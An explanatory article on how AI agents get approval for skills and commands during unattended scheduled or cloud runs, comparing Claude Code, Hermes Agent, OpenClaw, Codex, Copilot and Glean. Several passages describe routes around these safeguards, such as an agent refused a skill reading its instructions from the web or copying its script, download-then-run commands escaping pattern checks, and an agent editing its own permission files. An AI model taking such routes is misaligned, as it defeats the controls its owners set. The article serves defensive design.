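# Approving agent skills when no one is present: background, scheduled and cloud-hosted agents

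## Skills, approval prompts and agents that run alone

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the steps the model chooses, such as reading files, running commands or calling other services. Agents gain new abilities through skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a certain kind of task. Since a skill can change what an agent does on someone's machine, many products pause and ask for approval before they install one or run the commands it calls for. This pause, called an interactive confirmation, works only if someone is there to answer. When agents run unattended, such as overnight, on timers or on remote machines, the approval has to come from somewhere else, or the agent has to do without it.

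Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Other companies' agents now read the same folders. The code-hosting service GitHub offers a single command that installs a skill for its own agent, Copilot, or for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, among others (GitHub, 2026).

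### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata, including a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as ordinary text, in any form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. An optional, experimental metadata field lists tools that the skill may use without asking, though support for it may vary between agents.

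An agent loads a skill in stages. At the start of a session, the model receives only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). If a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the body of SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them for the task.

Anthropic illustrates the sequence with a skill for PDF documents. When a user asks for help with a form, the model has seen only the skill's name and description. Based on these, it reads SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one, forms.md, with instructions for filling in forms, and the model reads that too. The folder also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF. The agent can run the script without loading its source code, so only the output reaches the model.

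A skill's script can run without the model ever reading it, and a person who approves the skill after reading only SKILL.md has not read the script either. Anthropic therefore advises users to read all the bundled files before using a skill from a less trusted source, paying particular attention to code dependencies and anything that connects to outside networks.

No one can tell from a list of installed skills which ones a given run will use. The model picks a skill by comparing its description with the task, and Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, describes that choice as probabilistic, with no compiler or type checker to confirm that the model picked the right one. A user can avoid this by calling a skill by name, and in Claude Code a skill's author can switch off automatic selection for that skill. But nobody is there to type the name in an unattended run, so a skill can be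 called by name only if the owner wrote it into the job's prompt beforehand.

### Four things a person may have to approve

Depending on the product, "approving a skill" can mean approving its installation, its loading, a command, or access to credentials and networks.

Installing a skill puts its folder where the agent can find it. In Gemini CLI, the terminal agent covered by Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, a user who installs a skill from a remote address has to confirm the source. Gemini CLI also picks up skills from a folder inside the current project, so a colleague who commits a skill to the shared code in effect delivers it to everyone working on the project. A project skill takes precedence over a built-in or personal skill of the same name, so an approval that records only a name may apply to different files from the ones someone reviewed. Updates cause a similar problem because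 the GitHub command has an option that updates every installed skill without a prompt.

Loading comes later, when the model wants to use what is already installed. In Gemini CLI this is a separate request. The model calls a tool that, according to Google's *Activate skill tool (activate_skill)*, takes the name of the skill as its only argument and is closed to the user. A confirmation prompt then appears with the skill's name, its purpose and the path of the folder it would open up, as Google's *Agent Skills* sets out. The instructions enter the conversation only after the user agrees. Someone who wants to know what they contain has to open the file separately. (Google replaced Gemini CLI with another tool, Antigravity CLI, for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June 2026.)

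Once loaded, a skill's instructions may call for the agent to run a script, delete a directory or fetch a package. In Manual mode, one of Claude Code's several permission modes, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The program, not the model, performs this check. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

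The person who gives an agent its tasks often does not control its access to credentials and networks. GitHub restricts the internet access of its cloud-hosted Copilot agent with a firewall. Organisation owners and repository administrators control the firewall's settings, and they may not be the people giving the agent its tasks. The firewall covers processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not the setup steps that prepare the machine or the servers that connect the agent to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitHub also prevents Copilot from accessing passwords and tokens that a project stores as ordinary secrets for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

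OpenClaw is a personal agent that people can run on their own machines. In the version that OpenClaw's *Skills* covers, the owner can configure a key for an outside service and attach it to a particular skill. OpenClaw adds the key to its own environment when a run starts and removes it when the run ends. The key is therefore available before the model has chosen any skill, and it stays available during the run even if the model never loads the skill it was meant for.

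Approving one of these four need not mean approving the others. OpenClaw lets an owner write an allowlist of the skills an agent may use, but warns that the list does not limit shell commands. An agent with shell access needs separate restraints, such as a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code), its own user account on the machine, or rules on which commands may run. Separate approvals also help the owner, who can install a skill for writing release notes, let the agent load it and allow the command that reads the project's history, and still refuse it internet access.

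Some products combine approvals. When a Gemini CLI user agrees to load a skill, the agent also gains permission to read everything in that skill's folder. Claude Code's scheduled tasks include all of the owner's connectors by default. These are links to services such as Slack or an issue tracker, and the agent can both read and write through them. An owner who accepts the default when setting up a nightly report therefore grants access that the report may not need.

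### Three kinds of unattended run

An unattended run is one in which no one is expected to be available to answer questions, though someone may still be reachable. The person who started the work may be asleep, in a meeting or looking at another window, and products differ in how that person can get back to the agent.

#### The cloud-hosted coding agent

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that developers can give a task by assigning it an issue, mentioning Copilot in a comment or writing a prompt. The agent works on a temporary machine, where it can change code and run tests. It puts its changes on a separate branch, leaving the main version of the code untouched, and can open a pull request, a proposal that others review before it is merged. An automation can also start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, so the person who set up the automation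 may have done so long before a run begins.

The developer can return to the session while it runs. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a person who starts work at a desk, closes the laptop and redirects the agent from a phone. A new instruction takes effect after the agent finishes its current tool call. The developer can also stop the run, and is listed as a co-author on the commits. Steering or stopping the agent depends on the developer choosing to check the session, which lasts at most 59 minutes, and no setting extends that limit. Once the session ends, the developer can only review the result.

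#### The scheduled job

A scheduled task in Claude Code consists of a saved prompt, the code repositories it works on and a set of connectors. Anthropic runs it on its own infrastructure or on an organisation's machines, even when the owner's laptop is closed. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, which uses an earlier name for the feature, gives the example of a job that takes the top bug from a tracker at 2 a.m. every day, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request.

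The owner writes and saves the prompt for such a run in advance, and a schedule, a change in the repository or a call from another program starts the run later, often after weeks. Anthropic treats the saved prompt as the agent's assignment, but not as consent to particular actions during the run, because no one is typing it at the time. Text that another program sends when it triggers the job has even less authority. It is labeled as untrusted, and the agent is to follow instructions in it only if the saved prompt provides for that.

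The task belongs to one person's account, and its commits and messages go out under that person's name. Colleagues may see a pull request from someone who wasn't working when it was opened. The owner can open the run as an ordinary session to read what the agent did, continue the conversation, or answer a question if the agent stopped to ask one.

#### The always-on personal agent

OpenClaw works through a program called the Gateway, which stays running and passes work to the agent. The owner can start a run by sending a chat message. Stored jobs can start on a timer or in response to an event, as OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains, and they survive if the Gateway restarts. Up to eight stored jobs normally run at once.

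Many of these jobs begin when the owner has asked for much the same thing several times and the agent offers to schedule it. The agent restates the task and timing in plain words, waits for confirmation, creates the job and runs it once as a visible test. The owner's confirmation approves the creation of the job, but the rules on tools and approvals still determine what the agent may do in each run.

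By default, the results arrive in the conversation where the owner made the request. In principle, this makes the owner easier to reach than the owner of a job on a remote server, because the agent already writes to an app that the owner reads. But the scheduler ends a separate agent job after 60 minutes unless the owner sets another limit, so a message sent during the night may well go unread until the job is over.

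### The nightly update

A small team might use an agent to update its web application's dependencies, the libraries by other people that the application relies on. Every night at 02:00, the agent looks for new versions, installs them, runs the tests and opens a pull request for someone to read in the morning.

One night a library has a new major version that renames several functions, and the application's tests fail. The library's publisher offers a skill for this change, with instructions and a script that rewrites the old function calls. The agent finds that it cannot complete the update without the skill. Nobody on the team has seen or approved it, and no permission given in advance covers it.

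With a developer at the keyboard, the agent might ask up to four questions. May it install the folder from the publisher's site? May it load the instructions? May it run the script on the team's code? And may the script use the team's access token to download a package from a private server? At 02:00 the developer who set up the job is asleep. The possibilities are these:

- The team has given advance approval, for instance through a written rule that admits any skill from this publisher, or an allowlist with this skill on it.
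- The team has fixed an approved skill set for the job before the run begins, and the agent works with what is in it.
- The system refuses the skill because no approval is available, which engineers call failing closed. The agent leaves this library at its old version and continues with the others, or the whole run ends.
- The system lets the agent go ahead for want of an answer, which is to fail open.
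- The run waits for someone to respond, or the agent stores the skill for review, unusable until a developer accepts it, and leaves the update for another night.
- A reviewing model, meaning a second AI model that judges proposed actions in place of a person, allows or blocks the steps.

A team can also combine these approaches. It might use a rule to allow skills from a few publishers, have a model review individual commands, and hold any request that involves the access token until morning.

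## What a system does when nobody can answer

When an agent reaches a step that needs approval and nobody is there to give it, the software running the agent has to allow the step, refuse it and let the agent continue, stop the run, or wait. The outcomes for the unapproved skill in the nightly update would be as follows.

| Outcome | The step | The rest of the run | In the nightly update |
|---|---|---|---|
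| Allow | Runs without approval | Continues | The agent installs the publisher's skill and runs its script |
| Refuse and continue | Does not run, and the model receives an error | Continues, and the model chooses what to do next | The agent leaves the library at its old version or looks for another way to change the code |
| Stop | Does not run | Ends | The developers find an unfinished job and a reason for it |
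| Wait | Does not run yet | Pauses until someone answers or a time limit expires | The job sits at the request, possibly until morning |

Allowing the step is failing open, while refusing and stopping both fail closed.

A system that waits for an answer must still do something when the time limit expires. Hermes Agent, a personal agent developed by Nous Research, runs scheduled jobs and takes requests through chat apps. According to Nous Research's *Security*, it waits 300 seconds for an answer by default and then denies the command. If nobody is expected to be there, the wait only delays the refusal, and a job that met ten such prompts would spend 50 minutes waiting. Claude Code allows longer pauses. Since April 2026, a developer can have it pause an unattended run at a particular step and resume it later (*Claude Code Changelog*, 2026).

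### Hermes Agent before and after April 2026

Hermes compares each shell command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion, dropping a database table, stopping a system service and feeding a download straight into a shell. In an ordinary session, unless a reviewing model has already settled the matter, the owner can deny a matching command or allow it once, for the session or always. A skill is affected only when its instructions lead the agent to run a matching command.

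Until 19 April 2026, Hermes automatically approved every dangerous command in scheduled jobs because no user was present to approve them. The developer teknium1 (2026) gave this reason in *feat* when changing the behaviour, and called it "a potential security hole". It gave the widest permissions to the runs with the least supervision. For example, Hermes would have asked a user who was present before running a recursive deletion, but it ran the same command in a scheduled job without asking. The old behaviour did have some practical sense, since a job that hangs at a prompt nobody can see is of little use to its owner.

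The change added a setting called `cron_mode`, named after the Unix scheduler. Its value `approve` keeps the old behaviour. Under `deny`, which became the default, Hermes blocks the command and sends the model an error that includes the reason, that no user is present to approve the command, and an instruction to find another approach. The model gets the same kind of response when a person chooses "deny" at the keyboard. A denial does not end the agent's loop of choosing a step, running it and reading the result, which teknium1 considered the key point.

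The April change still left a gap, because scripted runs outside the scheduler went on approving dangerous commands. Hermes now has three settings for runs without a user, and all of them default to `deny`:

- `cron_mode` covers scheduled jobs.
- `single_query_mode` covers a run that someone starts with one prompt from the command line and that exits after a single turn.
- `unattended_mode` covers runs that another program starts through a webhook (an automatic message from one service to another) or through Hermes's programming interface.

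Under `unattended_mode`, Hermes refuses at once instead of waiting the full 300 seconds. The exception is programs that can pass an approval request to someone and return the answer.

Some dangerous commands still run when all three settings are set to `deny`. Hermes skips the check when the agent works inside a container such as Docker, on the grounds that a destructive command there cannot harm the host machine. This is reasonable for the host's files, but the agent could still misuse an access token that the owner has placed in the container. The owner can also switch approvals off altogether, and doing so in the configuration file affects every scheduled job under the same profile.

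The permanent allowlist is easier to overlook. When an owner answers "always" to a prompt, Hermes saves the pattern and may apply it in unattended runs too, so an approval given months ago can still affect what a job does. Nous Research advises owners who remove an entry for safety reasons to restart the program, because a running session can keep using the old list.

Other rules apply in every mode. Hermes refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the root of the file system, even if the owner has set scheduled jobs to `approve`. Owners can add deny rules, which also apply inside containers. If a call to an outside tool would exceed the owner's declared spending limit, Hermes asks first, or refuses if nobody can answer, even with approvals switched off.

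### What a refused agent does next

Someone who denies a command at the keyboard can usually watch what the agent tries instead. Nobody watches a scheduled run, so it matters a lot what the refusal was meant to prevent.

Sometimes the program refuses a command so that the agent will write a safer one. For example, Claude Code stops `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` because, if the variable DIR is empty, the command deletes everything from the root of the file system. Anthropic recommends using either a fixed path or a form of the command that fails with an error when the variable is empty. The agent can then delete the intended files without putting the rest of the machine at risk.

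After Hermes or a similar system refuses the publisher's skill, the agent could also finish the nightly update in a harmless way. It could read the library's release notes, rename the old function calls itself and put the edits in the pull request. No unreviewed script would run, and a developer would see the edits in the morning.

But the agent could also open the publisher's site, read the same SKILL.md there as an ordinary web page and follow it. Or it could copy the skill's script into a new file in the project and run that. The team refuses unknown skills because nobody has read their instructions or code, yet in both cases the agent uses the unread material anyway, with the team's permissions. An agent told to find an alternative may well do either without bad intent, because these are the nearest options.

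Checks on commands have a similar weakness, because they rely on recognising the command's text. Nous Research's published patterns cover a download fed directly into a shell, but none covers saving the file first and running it as a separate step. Owners' deny rules also do not follow every variable, alias, renamed program or script. Nous Research tells owners who need real containment to use operating-system permissions and an isolated environment with restricted credentials and network access. In Claude Code, a rule against writing to a folder applies to the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but Anthropic notes that a script that opens the files itself can still write there.

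Hermes closes one such route. A Python script can delete files through Python's own functions, without issuing any shell command that the patterns could match. So when the agent runs a script through Hermes's code tool in a chat session, Hermes asks for approval of the whole script before it starts. In unattended runs, the three settings determine whether the script runs, and by default it does not.

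The wording of the refusal may also matter. In Hermes, the usual message encourages a scheduled agent to look for an alternative, but if a command matches one of the owner's deny rules, its message is not to retry or rephrase the command. The stricter wording seems more suitable for an unknown skill, perhaps with an instruction to note the missing skill and move on to the next library. Wording alone will not keep the skill's content out, so the team also has to restrict the network access and commands the agent could use to obtain and run it. Stopping the run instead removes the problem for that night, since the agent takes no further steps.

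### How OpenClaw and Claude Code handle a missing answer

OpenClaw has a separate setting for commands that need a prompt when no approval screen is reachable. As OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains, the owner can choose among three values:

- `deny`, the default, blocks the command.
- `allowlist` runs it only if it is on the owner's allowlist.
- `full` runs it.

For many owners, the middle value, `allowlist`, will have the same effect as `deny`. They will want prompts only for commands missing from the allowlist, and OpenClaw refuses those commands under both values. The two values differ mainly for an owner who wants a prompt before every command. When that owner's approval screen is unreachable, `allowlist` lets commands on the list run without a prompt and blocks the others.

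With `full`, OpenClaw asks for approval when a screen is connected and allows the command when none is, much as Hermes treated its scheduled jobs before April. The owner has to choose this setting explicitly, but OpenClaw's one-step preset for working without prompts also sets the fallback to `full`. An owner who later turns prompts back on should check the fallback too.

The products also detect absence differently. Hermes uses the type of run, while OpenClaw's fallback applies when no screen is reachable. If a laptop is connected but its owner is asleep, the fallback does not apply and the request waits for an answer. After a denial, OpenClaw normally posts a notice in the main agent's session so that the agent stops waiting for the command. It does not send these notices to subagents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a task.

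#### Refusals in Claude Code

In Claude Code's `dontAsk` permission mode, the session never waits for approval. The agent can still read files in its working directory, run shell commands that change nothing, and take any action that an allow rule covers or a hook approves. A hook is a script of the owner's that Claude Code runs before an action. Claude Code refuses nearly everything else that would have caused a prompt.

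The order of the checks can produce refusals that an owner does not expect. Anthropic lists the order as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a function in the developer's own program that can answer requests. `dontAsk` skips that function. If a team allows Git commands in general but has a narrower rule that asks before each push, a developer in a daytime session gets a prompt for the push. Under `dontAsk`, Claude Code refuses the push because it checks the ask rule before the allow rule. In this mode the agent also cannot ask the owner questions, even if an allow rule covers the tool for doing so.

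Claude Code treats unattended runs much the same way even without `dontAsk`. With the `-p` option, a program or script can pass Claude Code a prompt and collect the result non-interactively. From version 2.1.302, such a run starts in Manual mode by default, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the developer's program approves it. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait at a prompt and lets the turn continue. The setting also works in ordinary terminal sessions, so a developer can leave one running over lunch without the agent stopping at its first request for approval.

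Claude Code also has a `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips permission prompts and which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. Some actions still lead to a prompt or a denial in this mode. If a command would delete the user's home directory, for instance, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, which the developer can stop by pressing any key. If nobody does, Claude Code denies the command and gives the agent instructions on what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts of this kind, it denies such deletions immediately, without a prompt, until the developer sends a new message.

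Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a vendor's guide to this mode, reports that more tool calls have required approval since version 2.1.326 of 16 November 2026, and that Claude Code denies them when nobody can be asked. The denial rule matches Anthropic's description of the mode, but the version and date rest on Morph's account, which does not name the calls.

A check may also fail because the software performing it breaks down. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic gave developers an option that blocks an action if a hook in their program fails. Without the option, a failing hook lets the action run. A team that relies on a hook to recognise approved skills would need to turn the option on, or a crash in the hook could let an unknown skill through.

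Unanswered questions are harder to handle than unanswered permission requests. If nobody answers a permission request, the program can leave the step undone, but if nobody answers a question about which of two designs to follow, the agent has to guess or wait. Thariq, a developer on the Claude Code team, changed the question tool after hearing from many users that the agent's questions were unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs. The change became opt-in after complaints. Thariq had not designed the tool as a safety gate, but acknowledged that some users treated it as one. For teams that rely on a question to stop a risky action, a permission rule is safer.

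### An action that prompts only when someone is there

Glean's software lets companies build agents that act in their business applications, for example by creating tickets or posting comments. The same action can bring up a confirmation card when a user is present and run without one on a timer. According to Glean's *Run tools without user confirmation*, an administrator must make the tool eligible to run without confirmation, and the person who builds the agent must switch confirmation off for that step. The action can then run without a card when a schedule or an event, such as a new Slack message, starts the agent. In an interactive session, the card still appears unless the builder has turned it off there too.

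Glean's approach is a form of advance approval, because the administrator and the builder have both made a decision about the tool. The old Hermes behaviour also removed the check when no user was present, but the user's absence was the only reason for the approval. If the builder leaves confirmation on for a step in Glean, the agent asks for it regardless of what the administrator has chosen.

The case for such a rule is that a user who is already looking at the screen can confirm an action quickly, and the prompt catches the occasional wrong recipient or badly worded ticket. In a scheduled run, the same prompt would hold up the agent every time. But a wrong ticket does as much damage at night as during the day, and it may take longer for anyone to notice. So Glean's arrangement is sound only if the decision made in advance would have been good enough without the daytime prompts.

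The administrator's half of the approval is on by default for new custom actions and for tools that can write to systems through newly connected MCP servers. Glean does not automatically exclude tools that delete, close or archive things. The builder's box starts unchecked for newly added tool packs and MCP servers, so the builder may be the only person who has made an active decision. Glean recommends testing the agent in an interactive session first and turning destructive tools off. An interactive test shows how the agent behaves with current inputs, but the agent may receive quite different ones once it runs in response to incoming messages.

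### Stopping when a skill is unknown

A team can end a run as soon as the agent requests a skill that wasn't approved in advance. This prevents the agent from looking for a workaround, and the developers learn that something is missing. But if only one of ten libraries in the nightly update needs such a skill, ending the run may lose the whole night's work. Refusing the skill and continuing is better there, because the updates do not depend on each other.

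Stopping makes more sense if later steps build on the refused one, or if an incomplete result could be mistaken for a complete one. Suppose the job writes a weekly security report and the missing skill scans for known vulnerabilities. An agent that carries on may deliver a report that lists no vulnerabilities, and the reader has no reason to suspect that the scan never ran.

#### Counting refusals after each session

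KAPPA (She and Wang, 2026), a kit that uses agents to check the proofs in statistics papers, combines refusing with stopping. The agents run in Claude Code and translate a paper's proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A check can take hours, so a program called the driver divides it into short sessions of at most three results each and stores all progress in files.

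Nobody can grant permissions during these sessions, so a permission file allows only the kit's scripts and lists each way an agent may write the call. It blocks all other actions, such as attempts to reach the internet or edit the paper. An agent can continue its session after a refusal. When the session ends, the driver counts the refusals in the transcripts and stops if any of them blocked a command that should have run. It also stops when a session makes no progress, and writes the reason to a status file.

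This separates correct refusals from those caused by a mistake in the policy. If the permission file blocks an agent from reaching the internet, it is working as intended and the check can continue. If it blocks the agent from running the script that checks a proof, the next session would probably fail in the same way, and somebody needs to correct the file. A team running the nightly update could do something similar by listing the skills and commands the job needs and ending the run if any of them is refused.

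The team would have to build a way to stop the work outside the agent. In Claude Code, repeated blocks by a reviewing model do not end a `-p` run, and Anthropic states that the agent keeps working. KAPPA's driver can stop the work because it runs outside the sessions and reads their transcripts afterwards. The stop may therefore come late, since an agent may spend the rest of a session working around a missing command before the driver detects the problem.

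#### Checking the skills before the job starts

A missing skill causes the least trouble when it is discovered before the agent has done anything. Hermes lets an owner attach skills to a scheduled job, and Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a check before each run. The scheduler confirms that the attached skills have the settings, commands and credential files they need, that the model provider's key is available and that the results can be delivered. If something is missing, the scheduler marks the job `blocked_config`, sends one alert and does not call the model. Stopping at this point leaves no half-finished work, whereas cancelling a Hermes job in the middle of a run does not undo what the agent has already done.

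The scheduler does not repeat the alert at every attempt, and the blocked status clears after the next healthy run. This spares the owner nightly messages, but an owner who misses the one alert may not notice for some time that the job has stopped working. If an external tool server that worked earlier is reconnecting after a network fault, the job runs without it, but a server that has never connected blocks the run. Owners can turn off the whole check, in which case a faulty job starts and fails partway through.

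The check shows that a skill can run, not that anyone has approved it. If the publisher changes a skill's script overnight and the script needs the same commands and credentials as before, the skill still passes. To stop on an unknown skill, the scheduler would also have to compare the files with the version that the team approved. No check before the run would help with the library in the nightly update, because the agent discovers that it needs the publisher's skill only after the tests have failed. For that case, the team still needs a rule that applies during the run.

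### How often would a run stop?

Even if prompts are rare, whether it is acceptable to stop at every unanswered one depends on how many steps a run has. If each of n steps independently has probability p of causing a prompt, the share of runs that meet at least one prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step of a 30-step job has a 2% chance of triggering a prompt, the probability of finishing without one is 0.98^30, or about 0.55, so about 45% of runs would stop at least once. With nightly runs, the developers would find an unfinished job on about 14 mornings a month. At 0.2% per step, about 6% of runs would stop, or roughly two a month.

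Longer jobs need a much lower rate of calls that require a person. In She and Wang's case studies of seven papers, the agents made 11,341 tool calls, an average of more than 1,600 per paper. If each call had a 0.2% chance of needing a person who was not there, about 96% of checks of that length would stop before finishing. This may explain why KAPPA's permission file has to cover every form in which the agents call the kit's scripts, since an agent is likely to use any missing form eventually.

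The figures are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is weak for a job that repeats. If the nightly update needs the same unapproved command every time, it will stop every night until someone approves the command. After that, only something new will cause a prompt, such as a major version of a library or a skill that its publisher has changed.

By the same calculation, if a system refuses and continues, a 2% chance of refusal per step means about 45% of runs would contain at least one refusal. These runs still finish, and the developers find a pull request in the morning as usual. They can tell which libraries the agent skipped only if the job reports its refusals with the result.

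## Rules written in advance

A team can reduce the number of unanswered prompts by writing rules in advance for which requests it will accept. The software checks each request against these rules during the run, so nobody has to be present. But a rule also covers requests its author has never seen, so the author needs to know how the software applies the rule and exactly what the rule approves.

### How Claude Code decides a skill request

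The model in Claude Code loads a skill by calling a tool named Skill with the skill's name. The call goes through the same checks, in the same order, as a shell command: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and the developer's own function. If a hook blocks the call, no rule can override it, but if a hook allows the call, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules. Deny rules apply even in `bypassPermissions` mode, which approves nearly everything that no hook, deny rule or ask rule has stopped. In Manual and `dontAsk` modes, the call goes on to the allow rules.

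A broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless listing command that another rule allows. For the same reason, a team cannot deny all skills and then allow two of them. Denying the whole Skill tool hides it from the model, and an allow rule for a single skill does not bring it back.

The team could instead allow the two skills by name and run the job under `dontAsk`. However, Anthropic states that by default the model can load any skill unless its author has switched off automatic selection, so it is risky to assume that Claude Code refuses every skill missing from the allow rules. A hook that blocks every skill name except those two does not depend on that assumption.

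Claude Code checks the permission mode before the allow rules, so a list of allowed tools does not limit an agent in `bypassPermissions` mode. If a developer allows only the file-reading tool and then chooses this mode, Claude Code still approves shell commands and file edits.

### Who can override whom

An organisation can deploy managed settings to its developers' machines. These take precedence over user settings, project settings and anything a developer types when starting a run. A deny rule holds at any level, so a user and a project can each block what the other allows.

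Claude Code combines allow rules from different levels, so a developer can extend the organisation's list unless the organisation turns on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. With this setting on, Claude Code ignores the permission rules in all settings files except the managed ones, along with any allow rules given on the command line. Anthropic advises administrators who use it to move the deny and ask rules they rely on into the managed settings as well. The setting can also break a nightly job if the script that starts the job passes its own list of allowed tools, because Claude Code ignores that list and starts refusing some of the job's tool calls.

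Allow rules in a project's shared settings file take effect only after a user accepts a dialog saying they trust the folder. Without this check, anyone who can write to a repository could give the agent permissions on every machine that opens it. A run started with `-p` never shows the dialog, so a nightly job on a new machine may run without the project's allow rules, although the project's deny and ask rules still apply. The owner can mark the folder as trusted in a configuration file or keep the job's allow rules outside the repository.

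The agent ranks below all of these, and nothing it writes in the conversation changes a rule, but the rules are stored in files that it may be able to edit. In `acceptEdits`, the mode that approves ordinary file edits, Claude Code does not automatically approve changes to the `.claude` folder, which holds a project's settings and skills. In `bypassPermissions`, it approves those changes automatically, so an agent could add an allow rule that gives it more permissions the following night.

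Deny rules have one exception that particularly affects automated jobs. A plugin, a package that can bundle skills with other extensions, may contain a mod, which can also answer permission requests. If the machine has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login, a mod by default cannot approve what a deny rule refuses. Otherwise it can. Scheduled scripts often run on API keys, which do not count as such a login, so one badly chosen plugin could undo a job's deny rules on a server without managed settings.

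### What administrators can enforce

Rules can limit where skills come from, which skills the agent may load and which commands it may run. An organisation needs to consider all three, since none replaces the others.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that administrators of Codex, its coding agent, use a file called `requirements.toml` to set constraints that users cannot override. For Copilot, GitHub's *About enterprise-managed plugin standards* describes a central file that covers plugins and the marketplaces (catalogues) they come from. This feature was still in public preview in June 2026.

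| What the rule limits | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where skills come from | Lists of permitted and blocked plugin marketplaces | Administrators can supply marketplaces and control the plugins they import for the workspace | Available marketplaces, and plugins that users must or must not have |
| Which skills load | Allow and deny rules by skill name | No requirement for this in *Managed configuration* as of June 2026 | Only indirectly, by blocking the plugin that contains the skill |
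| Which commands run | Allow, ask and deny rules | Enforced rules can ask or forbid, but not allow | Not covered by the plugin standards |

Administrators can enforce command restrictions and deploy their own hooks in Claude Code and Codex. They can restrict plugin sources in Claude Code and Copilot. Only Claude Code supports rules for individual skills by name.

The controls on sources mostly concern plugins, but a colleague can also add a skill by committing an ordinary folder to the repository. Claude Code's managed setting `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` seems intended for this case. According to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a reference from the security vendor PromptArmor, the setting can lock all four kinds of customisation it covers or only those that an administrator names.

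In Codex, a marketplace that an administrator supplies makes plugins available more than it restricts them. According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, a trusted project's settings override an administrator's defaults but not enforced requirements. A repository can therefore turn on a plugin that an administrator has only set to "off" by default. In Copilot, a repository cannot enable a plugin that the enterprise has blocked.

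For commands, Codex applies the strictest of all matching rules, so "forbidden" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow". The outcome is much the same as in Claude Code. The rules in `requirements.toml` can only add restrictions. Ordinary rules files grant permission to run a command outside the sandbox. An administrator can place these files in a system folder, and users and trusted projects can also supply them. Skills can be supplied at each of these levels too, so a trusted repository can deliver a skill together with the rule that allows its commands.

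A skill in Claude Code may also contain commands that run before the model reads the skill, and Claude Code inserts their output into the instructions. Administrators can switch this off with `disableSkillShellExecution`, in which case Claude Code inserts a notice in place of each output. The setting doesn't affect skills that come with the product or that the organisation deploys.

#### Whether the policy reaches the run

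If an organisation rolls out its rules only through device management, its developers' scheduled cloud jobs may run without them. A Claude Code session in an environment that Anthropic hosts does not read the settings file or device profile on a developer's machine. It follows only the settings that Anthropic delivers from its servers on the organisation's behalf.

Codex can fetch part of its policy from OpenAI's service when a user signs in. It uses a stored copy if that copy is still valid, and otherwise tries to download a new one. If the download fails, Codex continues without that part. A new machine has no stored copy, so a failed download is most likely to affect the short-lived machines that many unattended jobs use. A requirements file built into the machine's image is a separate layer and would still apply.

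Claude Code does not normally wait for a fresh copy of its server-delivered settings. An administrator can require one with a setting that makes the program exit if the download fails. A nightly job with this setting will occasionally miss a night, but it will never run without the policy.

Mistakes in the policy are another risk. If Claude Code cannot read a managed list of deny rules, it also doesn't apply the allow rules written beside it, because the author presumably meant the two to work together. If the whole settings file is malformed, Claude Code refuses to start. But if the operating system denies access to the file, for instance because only the root user may read it, sessions start without that file's rules. A `-p` run then prints a warning, which someone has to look for in the job's log.

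### Approving a class of steps

If Claude Code asks a developer for permission to run `npm test`, which starts a JavaScript project's tests, the developer can answer "Yes" to run the command once. The developer can also choose not to be asked again, and Claude Code then saves the rule `npm test *`. This rule allows the command with any arguments, in all future sessions anywhere in the repository. Either choice takes one keystroke, but the second also approves commands the developer has not seen.

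The project's configuration sets which program `npm test` runs. If a colleague or the agent later changes that entry, a rule that allows `npm test` still matches. Anthropic gives a more extreme example, a rule for `devbox run *`. Devbox runs whatever command follows `run`, so the rule would also allow a command that deletes the whole project.

Someone who answers a prompt knows what the agent is working on and can see the exact command and the preceding conversation, so they may notice that the agent has just read a strange web page. Someone who writes a rule in advance knows the job's purpose, the repository and the skills as they were on the day of writing, but not what the agent will have read, what arguments it will add or which files will be there when the rule applies.

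The author may also not foresee how rules combine. One rule might let the agent read the company's configuration files, and another might let it open pull requests in a public repository. Each is reasonable by itself, but together they allow the agent to publish a password. A person asked to let the agent open the pull request might notice the password in it, but a rule that checks only the form of the command would allow it.

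In other ways, the author of a rule is better placed. No agent is waiting for an answer, so the author has time to read the skill's script properly and ask a colleague to check the rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex lets authors attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and tests them when it loads the rule. One of OpenAI's examples is a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request on GitHub. The rule doesn't match if the agent puts an option between `pr` and `view`. An author can find gaps like this before the job runs.

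#### Turning past approvals into rules

Hermes Agent can derive rules from its owner's past approvals. Nous Research describes a command that searches the last 90 days for commands that matched a dangerous pattern and ran anyway, groups them and proposes entries for the permanent allowlist, such as `git push *` after 14 approvals. The owner must explicitly accept each proposal. Hermes never proposes some classes of command, including deletions, even if the owner has approved deleting the same build folder 100 times.

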